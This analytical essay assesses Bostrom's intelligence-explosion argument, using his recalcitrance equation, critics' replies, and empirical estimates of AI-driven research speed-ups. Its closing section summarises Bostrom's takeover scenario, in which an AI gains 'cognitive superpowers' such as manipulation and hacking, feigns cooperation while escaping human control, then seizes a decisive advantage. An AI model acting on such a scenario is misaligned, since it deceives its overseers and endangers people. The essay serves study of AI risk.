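Bostrom calls the rise from human level to superintelligence the "takeoff". It begins when a machine is roughly as capable as an ordinary adult and ends when it is vastly more capable than all of present humanity combined. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. In a moderate takeoff, people could use existing laws and institutions but would have little time to create new ones. For example, if cheap digital workers flooded the labour market over a few years, people who lost their jobs might force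 governments to raise unemployment benefits, but negotiating and enforcing a new treaty could take too long.

To estimate the speed, Bostrom uses a simple equation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort each unit of improvement takes. Doubling the effort makes the system improve twice as fast if recalcitrance stays the same, but no faster if recalcitrance also doubles.

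The equation is true more or less by definition, so we can't predict anything from it until we specify how the two quantities will change. Recalcitrance can go up or down. Bostrom compares it to a jigsaw puzzle, where the corners and edges are easy, the middle is harder, and the last few pieces are easy again because there are few places left to put them.

The effort to improve an AI system can come from the system itself, the project building it, or the rest of the world. At the self-improvement crossover, the system starts to contribute more than the other two combined. From then on, any gain in the system's ability also adds substantially to the effort to improve it.

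### Would machines be easy to improve?

Bostrom expects high recalcitrance on routes that do not involve machine intelligence. Better diets, for instance, mainly help people who are malnourished, and a vast amount of work on organisations makes humanity only a few percent more productive each year. He gives three main reasons a human-level machine might be much easier to improve.

Bostrom first suggests that researchers might lack only a single insight, and that finding it could take a system from below human level to far above it in one step. Thorstad replies that this is possible, but Bostrom offers no evidence that it is likely. AI has not developed this way so far. METR's time horizons have lengthened over many successive models, with no leap from far below human level to far above it.

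Bostrom's second reason is that a machine could learn from what people have already written. He imagines an AI that understands text as well as a ten-year-old but reads at a computer's speed, so that it could master the Library of Congress within a few weeks. Thorstad points out that humanity already has this knowledge, and that it has helped people only to a limited extent. But no individual has read more than a tiny part of the library, and a machine that had read it all could connect ideas that no one person knew. As Quanta Magazine reported, OpenAI's model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis by finding hidden connections between old concepts.

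A better objection appears in *Superintelligence 6*, a discussion that the researcher Katja Grace (2014) led in an online reading group on the book. One participant asked how a machine could learn to read so well without having already read most of the internet. This objection has held up very well, because developers trained language models on huge amounts of online text long before the models could do a professional's job. The gain from reading that text came on the way to human level, so it cannot also cause a sudden jump afterwards.

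The third reason is spare hardware, which Bostrom calls a "hardware overhang". If the first human-level program ran on a personal computer, its owners could run it on thousands of times as much hardware for about a million dollars, and custom chips might add another factor of ten to a hundred. Bostrom recognises that the first such program might instead need expensive supercomputers, which nobody could cheaply multiply. That is closer to the present situation, in which companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI chips. Some hardware would still be spare, because training a large model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so a company can use the same chips to run many copies once training is finished.

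Bostrom also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that people misjudge how far apart minds are. Among all possible minds, a "village idiot" and Einstein are almost identical, though people think of them as opposite extremes. An AI might therefore seem stupid for years and then pass both within a month. This would explain why people were surprised, but it is no reason to think that improvement gets easier at human level, since a machine improving at a steady rate could surprise people in the same way.

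### Would effort grow enough?

If effort grows quickly enough, takeoff can be fast even without low recalcitrance. Bostrom expects effort to grow in two phases. Once a system reaches human level, people will see its promise, so investors will put in more money and projects will hire more researchers. After the crossover, the system will do most of the work of improving itself. If it can improve without anyone having to build new equipment, Bostrom thinks its ability might double in seconds in some scenarios.

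In her post, Grace breaks this argument into ten steps and says she does not think it holds. The step she considers most controversial is that either growth will already be explosive before the crossover, or the crossover will be close. To show how far away a crossover can be, she imagines that Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster. If Google's employees spend half a percent of their working hours searching, they save 0.05 percent of their time. Google's next improvements then arrive only 1.0005 times as fast, even though its own staff use the product every day.

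Extra money may not bring the crossover much closer. Grace compared public funding for renewable energy with several measures of how the technology had improved. Funding rose steeply around 1980, but the measures improved at much the same rate throughout. Another participant replied that the cost of reading a human genome had fallen rapidly after the Human Genome Project increased funding. Two technologies are too few to settle the matter, but the comparison shows that Bostrom cannot simply assume more investment will bring much faster progress.

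The crossover also depends on what everyone else is doing. A project could improve very quickly and still depend mostly on outsiders if it bought their chips and used their discoveries. If competing AI projects were also improving, outside effort would grow too, and the crossover would move further away. A single project might then never reach it, even if AI systems as a whole were doing most AI research. That would weaken the case for one system pulling far ahead of the others, but AI as a whole could still improve rapidly.

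Investment also began rising earlier than in Bostrom's first phase, before AI reached human level. Spending on AI chips was already rising fast while models still failed at most ordinary professional work. Spending could rise further, but not from the level of a small, obscure research project, the case in which Bostrom expected the most dramatic increase.

### The worked example

Bostrom calculates what might happen after a system reaches the crossover, though he offers the calculation only as an illustration. He assumes that a constant amount of outside effort has been doubling the system's ability every 18 months, which he thinks roughly matches the historical pace of Moore's law combined with better software. Each doubling adds twice as much ability as the one before for the same effort, so recalcitrance, the effort needed to add each unit of ability, falls in inverse proportion to ability.

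Let I be the system's ability, measured so that I = 1 at the crossover, and let t be the number of months since then. Let k = ln 2/18, or about 0.0385 per month, which is the growth rate that doubles a quantity every 18 months. Outsiders contribute effort k and the system contributes kI, so at the crossover the two are equal. Recalcitrance is 1/I. The equation becomes:

dI/dt = (k + kI) ÷ (1/I) = k(1 + I)I

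Bostrom writes the right-hand side as (c + I)I, where c is the outside effort, and the two versions differ only in the units for ability. The solution is:

I/(1 + I) = ½ × 2^(t/18)

Ability reaches 2 after 7.5 months, as in the book. It reaches 1,000 after 17.97 months; Bostrom gives 17.9. At 18 months the right-hand side equals 1, which no finite value of I can satisfy, so ability grows without limit as that date approaches. All the growth beyond a thousandfold happens in the last 19 hours. Bostrom expects the pattern to break down as the system approaches the physical limits of computing, if not sooner.

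The result depends overwhelmingly on how recalcitrance changes. The table keeps everything else in the example the same, including recalcitrance at the crossover itself:

| Recalcitrance as ability rises | Time to double | Time to rise tenfold | Time to rise a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls in inverse proportion (Bostrom's example) | 7.5 months | 16 months | 18 months |
| Stays constant | 10.5 months | 3.7 years | 13 years |
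| Rises with the square root of ability | 13 months | 7.3 years | 129 years |
| Rises in proportion to ability | 15 months | 16 years | 2,100 years |

The same self-improving system could take a year and a half or 2,000 years to become a thousand times as capable. It would be hard to tell early on which was happening, because the first doubling takes only about twice as long in the slowest case as in the fastest.

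Self-improvement alone therefore isn't enough to cause an explosion. If the system improves itself but recalcitrance stays constant, a thousandfold gain takes 13 years. If recalcitrance falls as Bostrom assumes but the system contributes nothing to its own improvement, ability keeps doubling every 18 months, and a thousandfold gain takes 15 years. The time drops to 18 months only if recalcitrance falls and the system also improves itself.

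Bostrom could reply that the starting pace is too slow for a machine that works at electronic speeds. If ability were doubling every 18 days at the crossover instead of every 18 months, a thousandfold gain would take little more than five months with constant recalcitrance. But if recalcitrance rose in proportion to ability, the same gain would still take about 70 years. A faster start shortens the rise a great deal, but its length still depends on how recalcitrance changes.

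### Does Moore's law support the example?

Thorstad argues that Bostrom misreads the history behind the 18-month figure. Effort was not constant, because chip companies kept spending more on research. Thorstad cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping Moore's law going took an eighteenfold increase in research effort between 1971 and 2014. Bostrom acknowledges in an endnote that the industry's inputs had risen, but suggests that performance for a given amount of effort may still have doubled every 18 months once software is included.

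The eighteenfold increase in research effort weakens the example less than it seems to. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it rose about three-million-fold. By the end of the period, chip researchers were putting in eighteen times the effort and adding about three million times as many transistors each year, so the effort per added transistor had fallen by a factor of about 165,000. Thorstad describes recalcitrance as rising because he measures effort per doubling, whereas Bostrom's equation uses effort per unit. If recalcitrance falls at the slower rate these figures imply, the worked example reaches unlimited growth after about 23 months instead of 18.

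Thorstad's other, much more damaging objection is that Bostrom's example treats growth in hardware as growth in intelligence. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, an increase of about 33 million times, but it is implausible that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Thorstad also cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling.

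If each doubling of hardware adds the same amount of intelligence, chip researchers would have needed eighteen times as much effort by 2014 to produce the same yearly gain in intelligence. Recalcitrance would have risen eighteenfold, and Bostrom's equation would give slowing growth instead of an explosion.

A defender of Bostrom could answer that linear gains may look small only because of the scale. In the rating system used for chess, an extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. But neither scale measures how much more a system contributes to AI research as its hardware improves, which is the quantity Bostrom's equation depends on. Bostrom assumes that this contribution is proportional to ability. Thorstad is right that Moore's law cannot justify this assumption, but it doesn't refute it either.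 Estimates based on AI research itself are more relevant but inconclusive. For example, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes a 60 percent chance that progress will accelerate once AI does the research.

### Limits to self-improvement

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, shows that if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, growth settles to a constant rate, as in the last row of the table. Bostrom does discuss rising recalcitrance, although Benthall says he does not mention this possibility. Bostrom expects recalcitrance to rise for emulated brains once programmers have made the easy improvements. A fairer criticism is that Bostrom never works out a case in which recalcitrance rises, though he shows in detail how quickly ability could grow when it falls or stays constant.

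Benthall also argues that some parts of intelligence are hard to improve by self-modification. A more intelligent system has to make better predictions, so if prediction resists improvement, intelligence does too. He models the system as a Bayesian reasoner, which starts with a probability for each hypothesis and updates these "prior" probabilities as it receives data. There are four things it could improve:

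- **Accuracy.** It can reduce errors in its calculations, but it can't do better than a perfect calculation.
- **Speed.** It can find faster methods, but its hardware sets a limit.
- **Priors.** By definition these are the beliefs it holds before seeing any data, so it has no intelligent way to choose better ones.
- **Data.** Better data would help, but the system has to get it from the outside world.

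Benthall concludes that a system would mainly need faster hardware and better data, and that an intelligence explosion would be unlikely if these became harder to obtain as the system improved.

All four limits are real, but Benthall does not show that any system is near them. Perfect Bayesian calculation takes far too much computation for most complicated problems, so real systems use approximations, which may have a lot of room for improvement. In Bostrom's scenarios, the system also reads books, and it or its owners buy more computers, so he does not assume that it works on its software in isolation. Benthall accepts that his argument is not decisive.

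His point about data matters most where observations come slowly, as in drug trials, and least in mathematics. AI research falls somewhere in between, because its experiments run on computers but still take time and use expensive chips.

Thorstad makes a related argument about bottlenecks. If a process takes ten hours and a machine reduces nine of them to almost nothing, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. The remaining hour might be spent waiting for a factory to make new equipment. This is a strong objection to a takeoff lasting minutes or days, but a much weaker objection to a moderate one, because research that went ten times as fast would still compress a decade of progress into a year.

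*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a generally favourable review of the book, reports further doubts. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that AI research might stall because problems become exponentially more complex, which could also explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent despite having larger brains than people. Machines might then match human thinking and have much quicker access to knowledge without becoming superintelligent. Bengio himself called this a hypothesis, and whale brains are weak evidence about machines that engineers can redesign.

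Robin Hanson doubts that a single project would improve much faster than the rest of the world. He thinks of intelligence as a collection of many good mental modules, so there is "no one place to improve it". If he is right, many groups would probably advance together. They could still advance quickly, and humanity would then have no more time to prepare than if one project had advanced that quickly alone.

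### Bostrom's later work on timing

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers when people should build superintelligence, counting only the interests of those already alive. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since everyone now alive will eventually die without a radical advance in medicine. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. Building it immediately would then increase their life expectancy as long as the chance of its killing everyone was below about 97 percent, because a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years averages 42 years, which is more than 40.

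This model leaves out the option of waiting for safer methods. When Bostrom adds it, the best delay is usually no more than a few years, unless the initial danger is very high and safety research is slow. Under many of his assumptions, people do best by moving quickly to AI capable of general work and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully.

The value of such a pause depends heavily on the speed of the takeoff. In a slow or moderate takeoff, people could watch the system improve, decide that it was becoming dangerous and stop to work on safety. In a fast one, they would have to stop before the rapid improvement began. Bostrom treats the launch of superintelligence as a single event to keep the model simple. In a footnote, he allows that the real process may be more continuous, with many separate advances that people gradually build into the economy. People would then have more chances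 to pause, but no obvious moment to do so.

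## Do measurements of AI research support an intelligence explosion?

Whether Bostrom's equation produces an explosion depends on how much harder machines become to improve as they get better. The data so far suggest that an intelligence explosion is possible, but they are too uncertain to show that one is likely. AI probably does not yet speed up its own development enough to sustain one.

### Why progress might slow down

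Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. Each billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty drug approvals in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Chip companies needed eighteen times as much research effort to sustain Moore's law in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad argues that machines doing AI research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem and not from the researchers.

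He also expects bottlenecks, for example in search methods that may already be close to the best possible. Physical limits are another obstacle, because the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom. A new chip factory also costs billions of dollars. He repeats his point against Bostrom that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance.

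The chip figures are weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than they seem, because the number of transistors on a chip still doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort. This didn't lead to an explosion because transistors can't do research, so companies had to hire people to supply the extra effort. AI systems can also do the research that improves AI.

If performance rises only linearly, a thousand times as many transistors may produce much less than a thousand times as much research. An intelligence explosion therefore depends on how quickly AI's ability to do research grows compared with the amount of research needed to improve AI.

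### How the returns to research work

Chan and colleagues describe how an intelligence explosion could come from better software alone. AI systems take over more of AI research and do it faster, which has the same effect as hiring more researchers. This larger workforce then produces better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again. Software matters most in the near term because a company can use an improved model almost immediately, whereas new chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

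AI models could form a very large research workforce. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of text, each day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on attempts lasting up to eight hours. If models became as good as expert researchers without costing more to run, OpenAI could use them to do the daily work of about 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten either way, but even 2 million would be far more than the thousands of researchers that AI companies employ.

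Whether such a workforce keeps accelerating depends on the "returns to research effort", or r. This is the number of times the effective AI research workforce doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. The effective workforce counts AI systems by the number of human researchers who could do the same work.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, with no duplicated work. Each time the AI systems become twice as efficient, the same chips can run a workforce twice as large. But because ideas get harder to find, the next doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. With twice the workforce, it takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long. At r = 1.5, the next doubling takes 1.59 times as much work, so the larger workforce finishes it in 21 percent less time. At r = 0.7, it takes 2.69 times as much work, so the larger workforce needs 35 percent more time.

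| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for the workforce to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35 percent longer | 20 years |
| 1 | The same | 3.8 years |
| 1.2 | 11 percent shorter | 2.4 years |
| 1.5 | 21 percent shorter | 1.6 years |
| 1.9 | 28 percent shorter | 1.3 years |

The last column assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Chan and colleagues take this figure from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts the results of many tests on one scale. The figure is an estimate of how long better software takes to halve the computing needed to train a model of a given ability.

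If r is below 1, progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. A thousandfold increase in 20 years would still be a huge change. r cannot stay above 1 forever, because at r = 1.5, for example, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than two years. Chan and colleagues accept that r must fall below 1 as AI approaches the limits of computation and physics, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

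### Estimates of r

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r in three fields of AI research, including language models and computer vision, by comparing past progress with the growth in the number of researchers. Their central estimates, which Chan and colleagues cite, range from 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for language models is about 1.9, with a 90 percent interval from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values at which progress would slow down.

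Using the average of these estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. However, that average also implies that doubling the workforce makes research about 2.6 times as fast, which seems too high because larger groups would probably duplicate some work. If doubling the workforce only doubled the pace and r stayed at about 1.4, the tenfold speedup would take about two years.

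The estimates of r have more serious problems, and Chan and colleagues discuss several:

- **Computing power grew at the same time.** Some of the progress that the estimates credit to researchers may have depended on larger computers, in which case r would be lower without them.
- **Researchers are hard to count.** Ho and Whitfill used the number of people who had published papers in a field. This misses people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped.
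- **The estimates leave out some improvements.** Most cover only the first stage of training, so they omit later training and better tools, which would tend to make r too low.
- **Cheaper training is not the same as a larger workforce.** The estimates measure how much less computing a model takes to train. The size of an automated workforce depends more directly on how much computing a model takes to run.

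To link cheaper training to more research, Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to gains in capability, an assumption they call potentially questionable. It resembles Chalmers's proportionality thesis, and Thorstad's point about linear gains is a reason to doubt it. But capability could also matter more than the assumption allows, since a brilliant researcher may do things that many mediocre ones cannot.

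### How much AI research does AI already do?

AI's share of the work has risen quickly. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80 percent of its approved code by May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

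These figures do not measure how much faster research has become. If programmers spend a small part of their day typing code, an AI that writes all of it saves them only that part. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post from 2026, estimates that AI has made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The second estimate is smaller because engineering is one kind of research labour, labour is one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms are only part of AI progress.

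METR studied the question inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to internal data and staff. According to Globaia, it found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up in October, mostly by helping human researchers. AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training.

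A one-time doubling is a large effect, but an explosion requires each improvement in AI to speed up research enough to bring the next one sooner, even without more researchers or chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that even full automation would not be enough if ideas became harder to find too quickly. I. J. Good, by contrast, thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

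They estimate how strong the feedback would have to be, using Epoch AI's index of general capability. One point on the index is about the gap between the models Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. They assume algorithms become three times as efficient each year and research effort also triples. Multiplying the computing used to train a model by about 2.7 raises its score by about 6.5 points, and they assume multiplying algorithmic efficiency by the same factor has the same effect. On these assumptions, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made research at least 15 percent more productive.

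The actual productivity gain was probably lower than 15 percent per point. Anthropic's staff said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive, and Cunningham and colleagues think that figure is very likely too high. Claude's score rose by 16 points between early 2025, when coding agents had little proven benefit, and the release of Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, while a gain of 15 percent per point would have made staff more than nine times as productive.

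It is also unclear how much staff productivity gains speed up overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it had observed. The post guesses that making research labour five times as fast would be enough.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration. But their 9 percent is an average over a period when AI was improving rapidly, and they expect the gain per point to be rising. The gain could therefore pass the threshold before an average over several years showed it.

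### Capability and efficiency

Measuring the workforce with a single number implies that enough weak researchers are equal to one strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible. He doubts that any number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore separates progress in capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, how much work a given amount of computing does on those tasks.

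In his model, an explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks very quickly, but the tasks left to people still hold up the work. If only capability improves, AI can attempt more tasks but has to spread the same computing power across all of them.

Tadepalli estimates the returns on efficiency by comparing two growth rates. Each year, AI became about 2.5 times as efficient, while staff numbers at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold. Each doubling of research effort therefore brought about 1.07 doublings of efficiency, just above the 1 needed for acceleration.

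The returns on capability look much higher, at 3.45. Tadepalli derives this figure from METR's time horizons and from data on how long research tasks take people. He estimates that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the research work that only people could do before. This part of the calculation rests on little data, since only 15 of the tasks he used took people more than four hours. When he includes tasks of more than one hour, the returns fall to about 1.4, still above 1.

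Because these inputs are uncertain, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from plausible ranges. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of the simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, and that evidence is poor. The 95 percent intervals are wide, from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability.

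The more robust result is that efficiency was weaker than capability in 80 percent of the simulations. METR's latest time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about 4.3 months in Tadepalli's data. This faster growth raises the returns on capability, which already look high enough, but it doesn't make models more efficient to run, so it is weak evidence that an explosion is near.

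### Can AI choose the right experiments?

Tadepalli's model leaves out the possibility that AI might speed up research by becoming much better than people at deciding what to try, an ability researchers call "taste". Better taste reduces the number of experiments needed to make a discovery, so it could partly make up for a shortage of chips.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested whether AI could design experiments better than human experts. They wrote eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing data for training a language model, and recruited 24 experts from organisations including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The expert or model decided which experiments to run, and a separate AI wrote all the code, so a model could not win just by programming better. Experts and models had the same limit of 40 hours of computing on one advanced chip.

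Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model with the best expert attempt at each task. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37), equivalent to reaching an expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours. An average run cost about a thirtieth as much as paying an expert. Computing efficiency by this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

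The quality of the models' final results has not accelerated in the same way. Relative to the experts' results, it doubled every 14.6 months throughout 2023 to 2026. Models have been getting much quicker at matching a good human result, but have progressed beyond it at a steadier rate. Jaffe and Sherburn also acknowledge that the tasks had clear scores and quick feedback, and the researchers had already chosen the problems.

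AI seems to be worse at judging which problems are worth studying. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose between pairs of AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77 percent of the time. *rTaste* (2026) reports that research agents were also poor at judging experiments they had proposed themselves. It cites a METR assessment of four leading AI companies, which found no evidence that any of them relied on AI agents to set research agendas or decide budgets.

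Agreement with experts is an imperfect test because a model with better taste than the experts would sometimes disagree with them. Together, though, these studies suggest that AI can already speed up work on a defined problem but still needs people to define it.

### The strongest case against an explosion

At the end of 2025, a sceptic could still argue that there was no empirical support for an intelligence explosion. El Louadi (2025) wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that no AI system had sustained its own improvement and that people had made every major advance in AI design since 2023. He also noted that yearly spending on AI research had grown from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, had shrunk from 16.1 points to 3.6.

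The exam results are poor evidence, because gains must shrink as scores approach 100 percent. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its broader index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. El Louadi also wrote before Anthropic reported the rise from 1 to 26 percent in work done with only high-level supervision. His claim about self-sustaining improvement has held up better. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said that the company had not achieved AI that fully designs its own successor, and that such AI was "not inevitable".

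The best current objection to an intelligence explosion is that AI research may need ever more computing power for experiments. A method that works on a small model can fail on a large one, so researchers may have to test ideas at close to full size. If experiments needed proportionally more computing as training runs grew, millions of AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. Chan and colleagues accept that software alone could not produce an explosion in that case.

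Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure whether extra research labour can make up for a shortage of computing. They found that it could when they counted all the computing that companies used for research, but not when they counted only experiments at the scale of the largest models. Chan and colleagues add that researchers can already predict some results at large scale from very small experiments, and more research might improve these predictions.

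The history of AI partly supports the sceptics. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations, and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more at larger scales contributed a factor of about 2,700 to this gain, while changes whose benefit does not depend on scale contributed a factor of only about 2.6.

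Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme example to show how past software progress could fail to continue with a fixed stock of chips. Let A be the quality of the algorithms and T the computing used for training, and suppose capability equals T multiplied by whichever of A and T is smaller. If both are 100, capability is 10,000, and making the algorithms a thousand times better would not raise it without more chips. Real algorithms are unlikely to depend this much on scale.

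Better algorithms probably account for most AI progress. *My picture of the present in AI* puts their share at perhaps 60 or 80 percent. But finding them can take a lot of computing. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments.

Another obstacle is that training runs can take three months or more, whereas in Chan and colleagues' calculation the ninth doubling of efficiency takes about two weeks, so companies could not train a new model from scratch for every doubling. They could combine several improvements in one run or keep improving an existing model, but Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how far this would work.

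Some tasks may also resist automation. Tadepalli's model gives a formula for how much faster research could become if AI did its share of the tasks instantly and people did the rest. The answer depends on whether extra work on some tasks can compensate for too little work on others:

| Share of research tasks that AI can do | Greatest speed-up if extra work cannot compensate | Greatest speed-up on Tadepalli's main assumption |
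|---|---|---|
| 26 percent | 1.4 times | 2.2 times |
| 50 percent | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90 percent | 10 times | About 370 times |

Nobody has measured how well extra work on the tasks AI can do makes up for too little work on the tasks it can't do in AI research, so the last 10 percent of tasks could limit progress severely or only slightly. In either case, the limit rises as AI learns to do more, and an explosion could continue if automation advanced quickly enough.

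Even a real acceleration might be brief or narrow. Suppose two steps of training each use half the computing, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Eliminating all the computing for that step would only double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They also think AI might improve rapidly at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, while improving slowly at everything else. AI's ability to do AI research could then explode without leading to superintelligence, which has to exceed people in nearly all domains.

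### Which measurement would settle most?

In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing how fast AI becomes more efficient would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an intelligence explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove only 24 percent. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations where efficiency growth was in the lowest fifth of its range, and in 85 percent of those where it was in the highest fifth.

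The same measurement could reverse Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that AI has not reached the threshold. They assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite an estimate of ten times. The doubling time that Chan and colleagues take from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* works out at about six times. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a range of 16 to 60 times. If everything else in the calculation stays the same, the threshold falls as efficiency growth rises:

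| Yearly gain in efficiency | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 15 percent |
| 6 times | 9 percent |
| 10 times | 7 percent |
| 16 times | 6 percent |
| 60 times | 4 percent |

With an actual gain of at most about 9 percent per point, the first row implies no self-sustaining acceleration, the second is borderline and the rest allow it. The higher figures probably overstate the case for acceleration. MIRI's estimate measures how efficiently developers can match abilities that earlier models already had, which is probably easier than creating new ones. Research effort may also have grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, which would raise the threshold further. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

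An average rate of efficiency growth would therefore not be enough. AI companies would need to report how much computing it takes to train and run models of a fixed ability, at several sizes, and how much they spend on researchers, experiments and AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could also give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing and compare their progress. This would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing or both.

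The most informative measurement would be how fast efficiency improves when AI labour grows but the supply of chips does not. If efficiency kept improving quickly, the best objection to a software explosion would fail. If progress slowed sharply, AI could still overtake people in more and more fields, but only as fast as companies could build and power new chips.

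## Would greater intelligence give machines power over people?

Machines could become far more intelligent than people and still have no say over what happens on Earth. To take the leading role, they would also need power. Greater intelligence would probably bring them a lot of it, more because machines can work in huge numbers and share what they learn than because each one is clever. For now, though, they depend on people for almost everything physical.

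### The gorilla problem

Bostrom makes the usual argument that intelligence brings power by comparing humans with gorillas. Stuart Russell calls this "the gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019). The NZ Herald quotes him as saying that gorillas have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". If a modest mental advantage put people in charge of the other apes, a much larger one should put machines in charge of people.

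Machines would not have to be better at everything to gain power over people. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, has argued that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people. By Kelly's reasoning, people are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, yet people still have power over them.

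Russell also mentions the argument that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world, which he thinks hardly merits refutation. It is a poor reason to dismiss the dangers of AI, but calculators do show that some kinds of superiority bring no power, and we can't learn from the comparison with gorillas which kinds do.

### Bostrom's route to power

Bostrom names six abilities that would matter most to an AI trying to take control, and calls them "cognitive superpowers". *Superintelligence 8* (2014), from the reading group that Katja Grace led, summarises them:

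- improving its own intelligence
- strategy, for reaching distant goals despite opposition
- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control
- hacking, for stealing computers, money and infrastructure
- technology research, for creating military force or surveillance
- economic productivity, for earning money to spend on everything else

An AI has one of these superpowers only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation, so a machine that could out-hack any individual expert might still fall far short. But one superpower could lead to others. An AI that was brilliant at AI research might build itself the social skills it lacked, if the two abilities are closely enough related, which Chalmers left as an open question.

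Bostrom describes how an AI could take over the world if it wanted to. In his scenario, researchers build an AI that becomes the main force behind its own improvement. It develops any superpowers it lacks, makes a long-term plan and pretends to be cooperative while it escapes human control. Finally it acts openly, perhaps killing people at the outset so that they cannot resist. By then it has a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world. The result is a "singleton", a world order in which a single agent makes the highest-level decisions and has no serious rival.

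*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's central argument, includes the premise that a superintelligence would have "the cognitive and physical means" to control every resource on Earth. Readers can easily forget the physical means because the six superpowers Bostrom lists are all mental skills.

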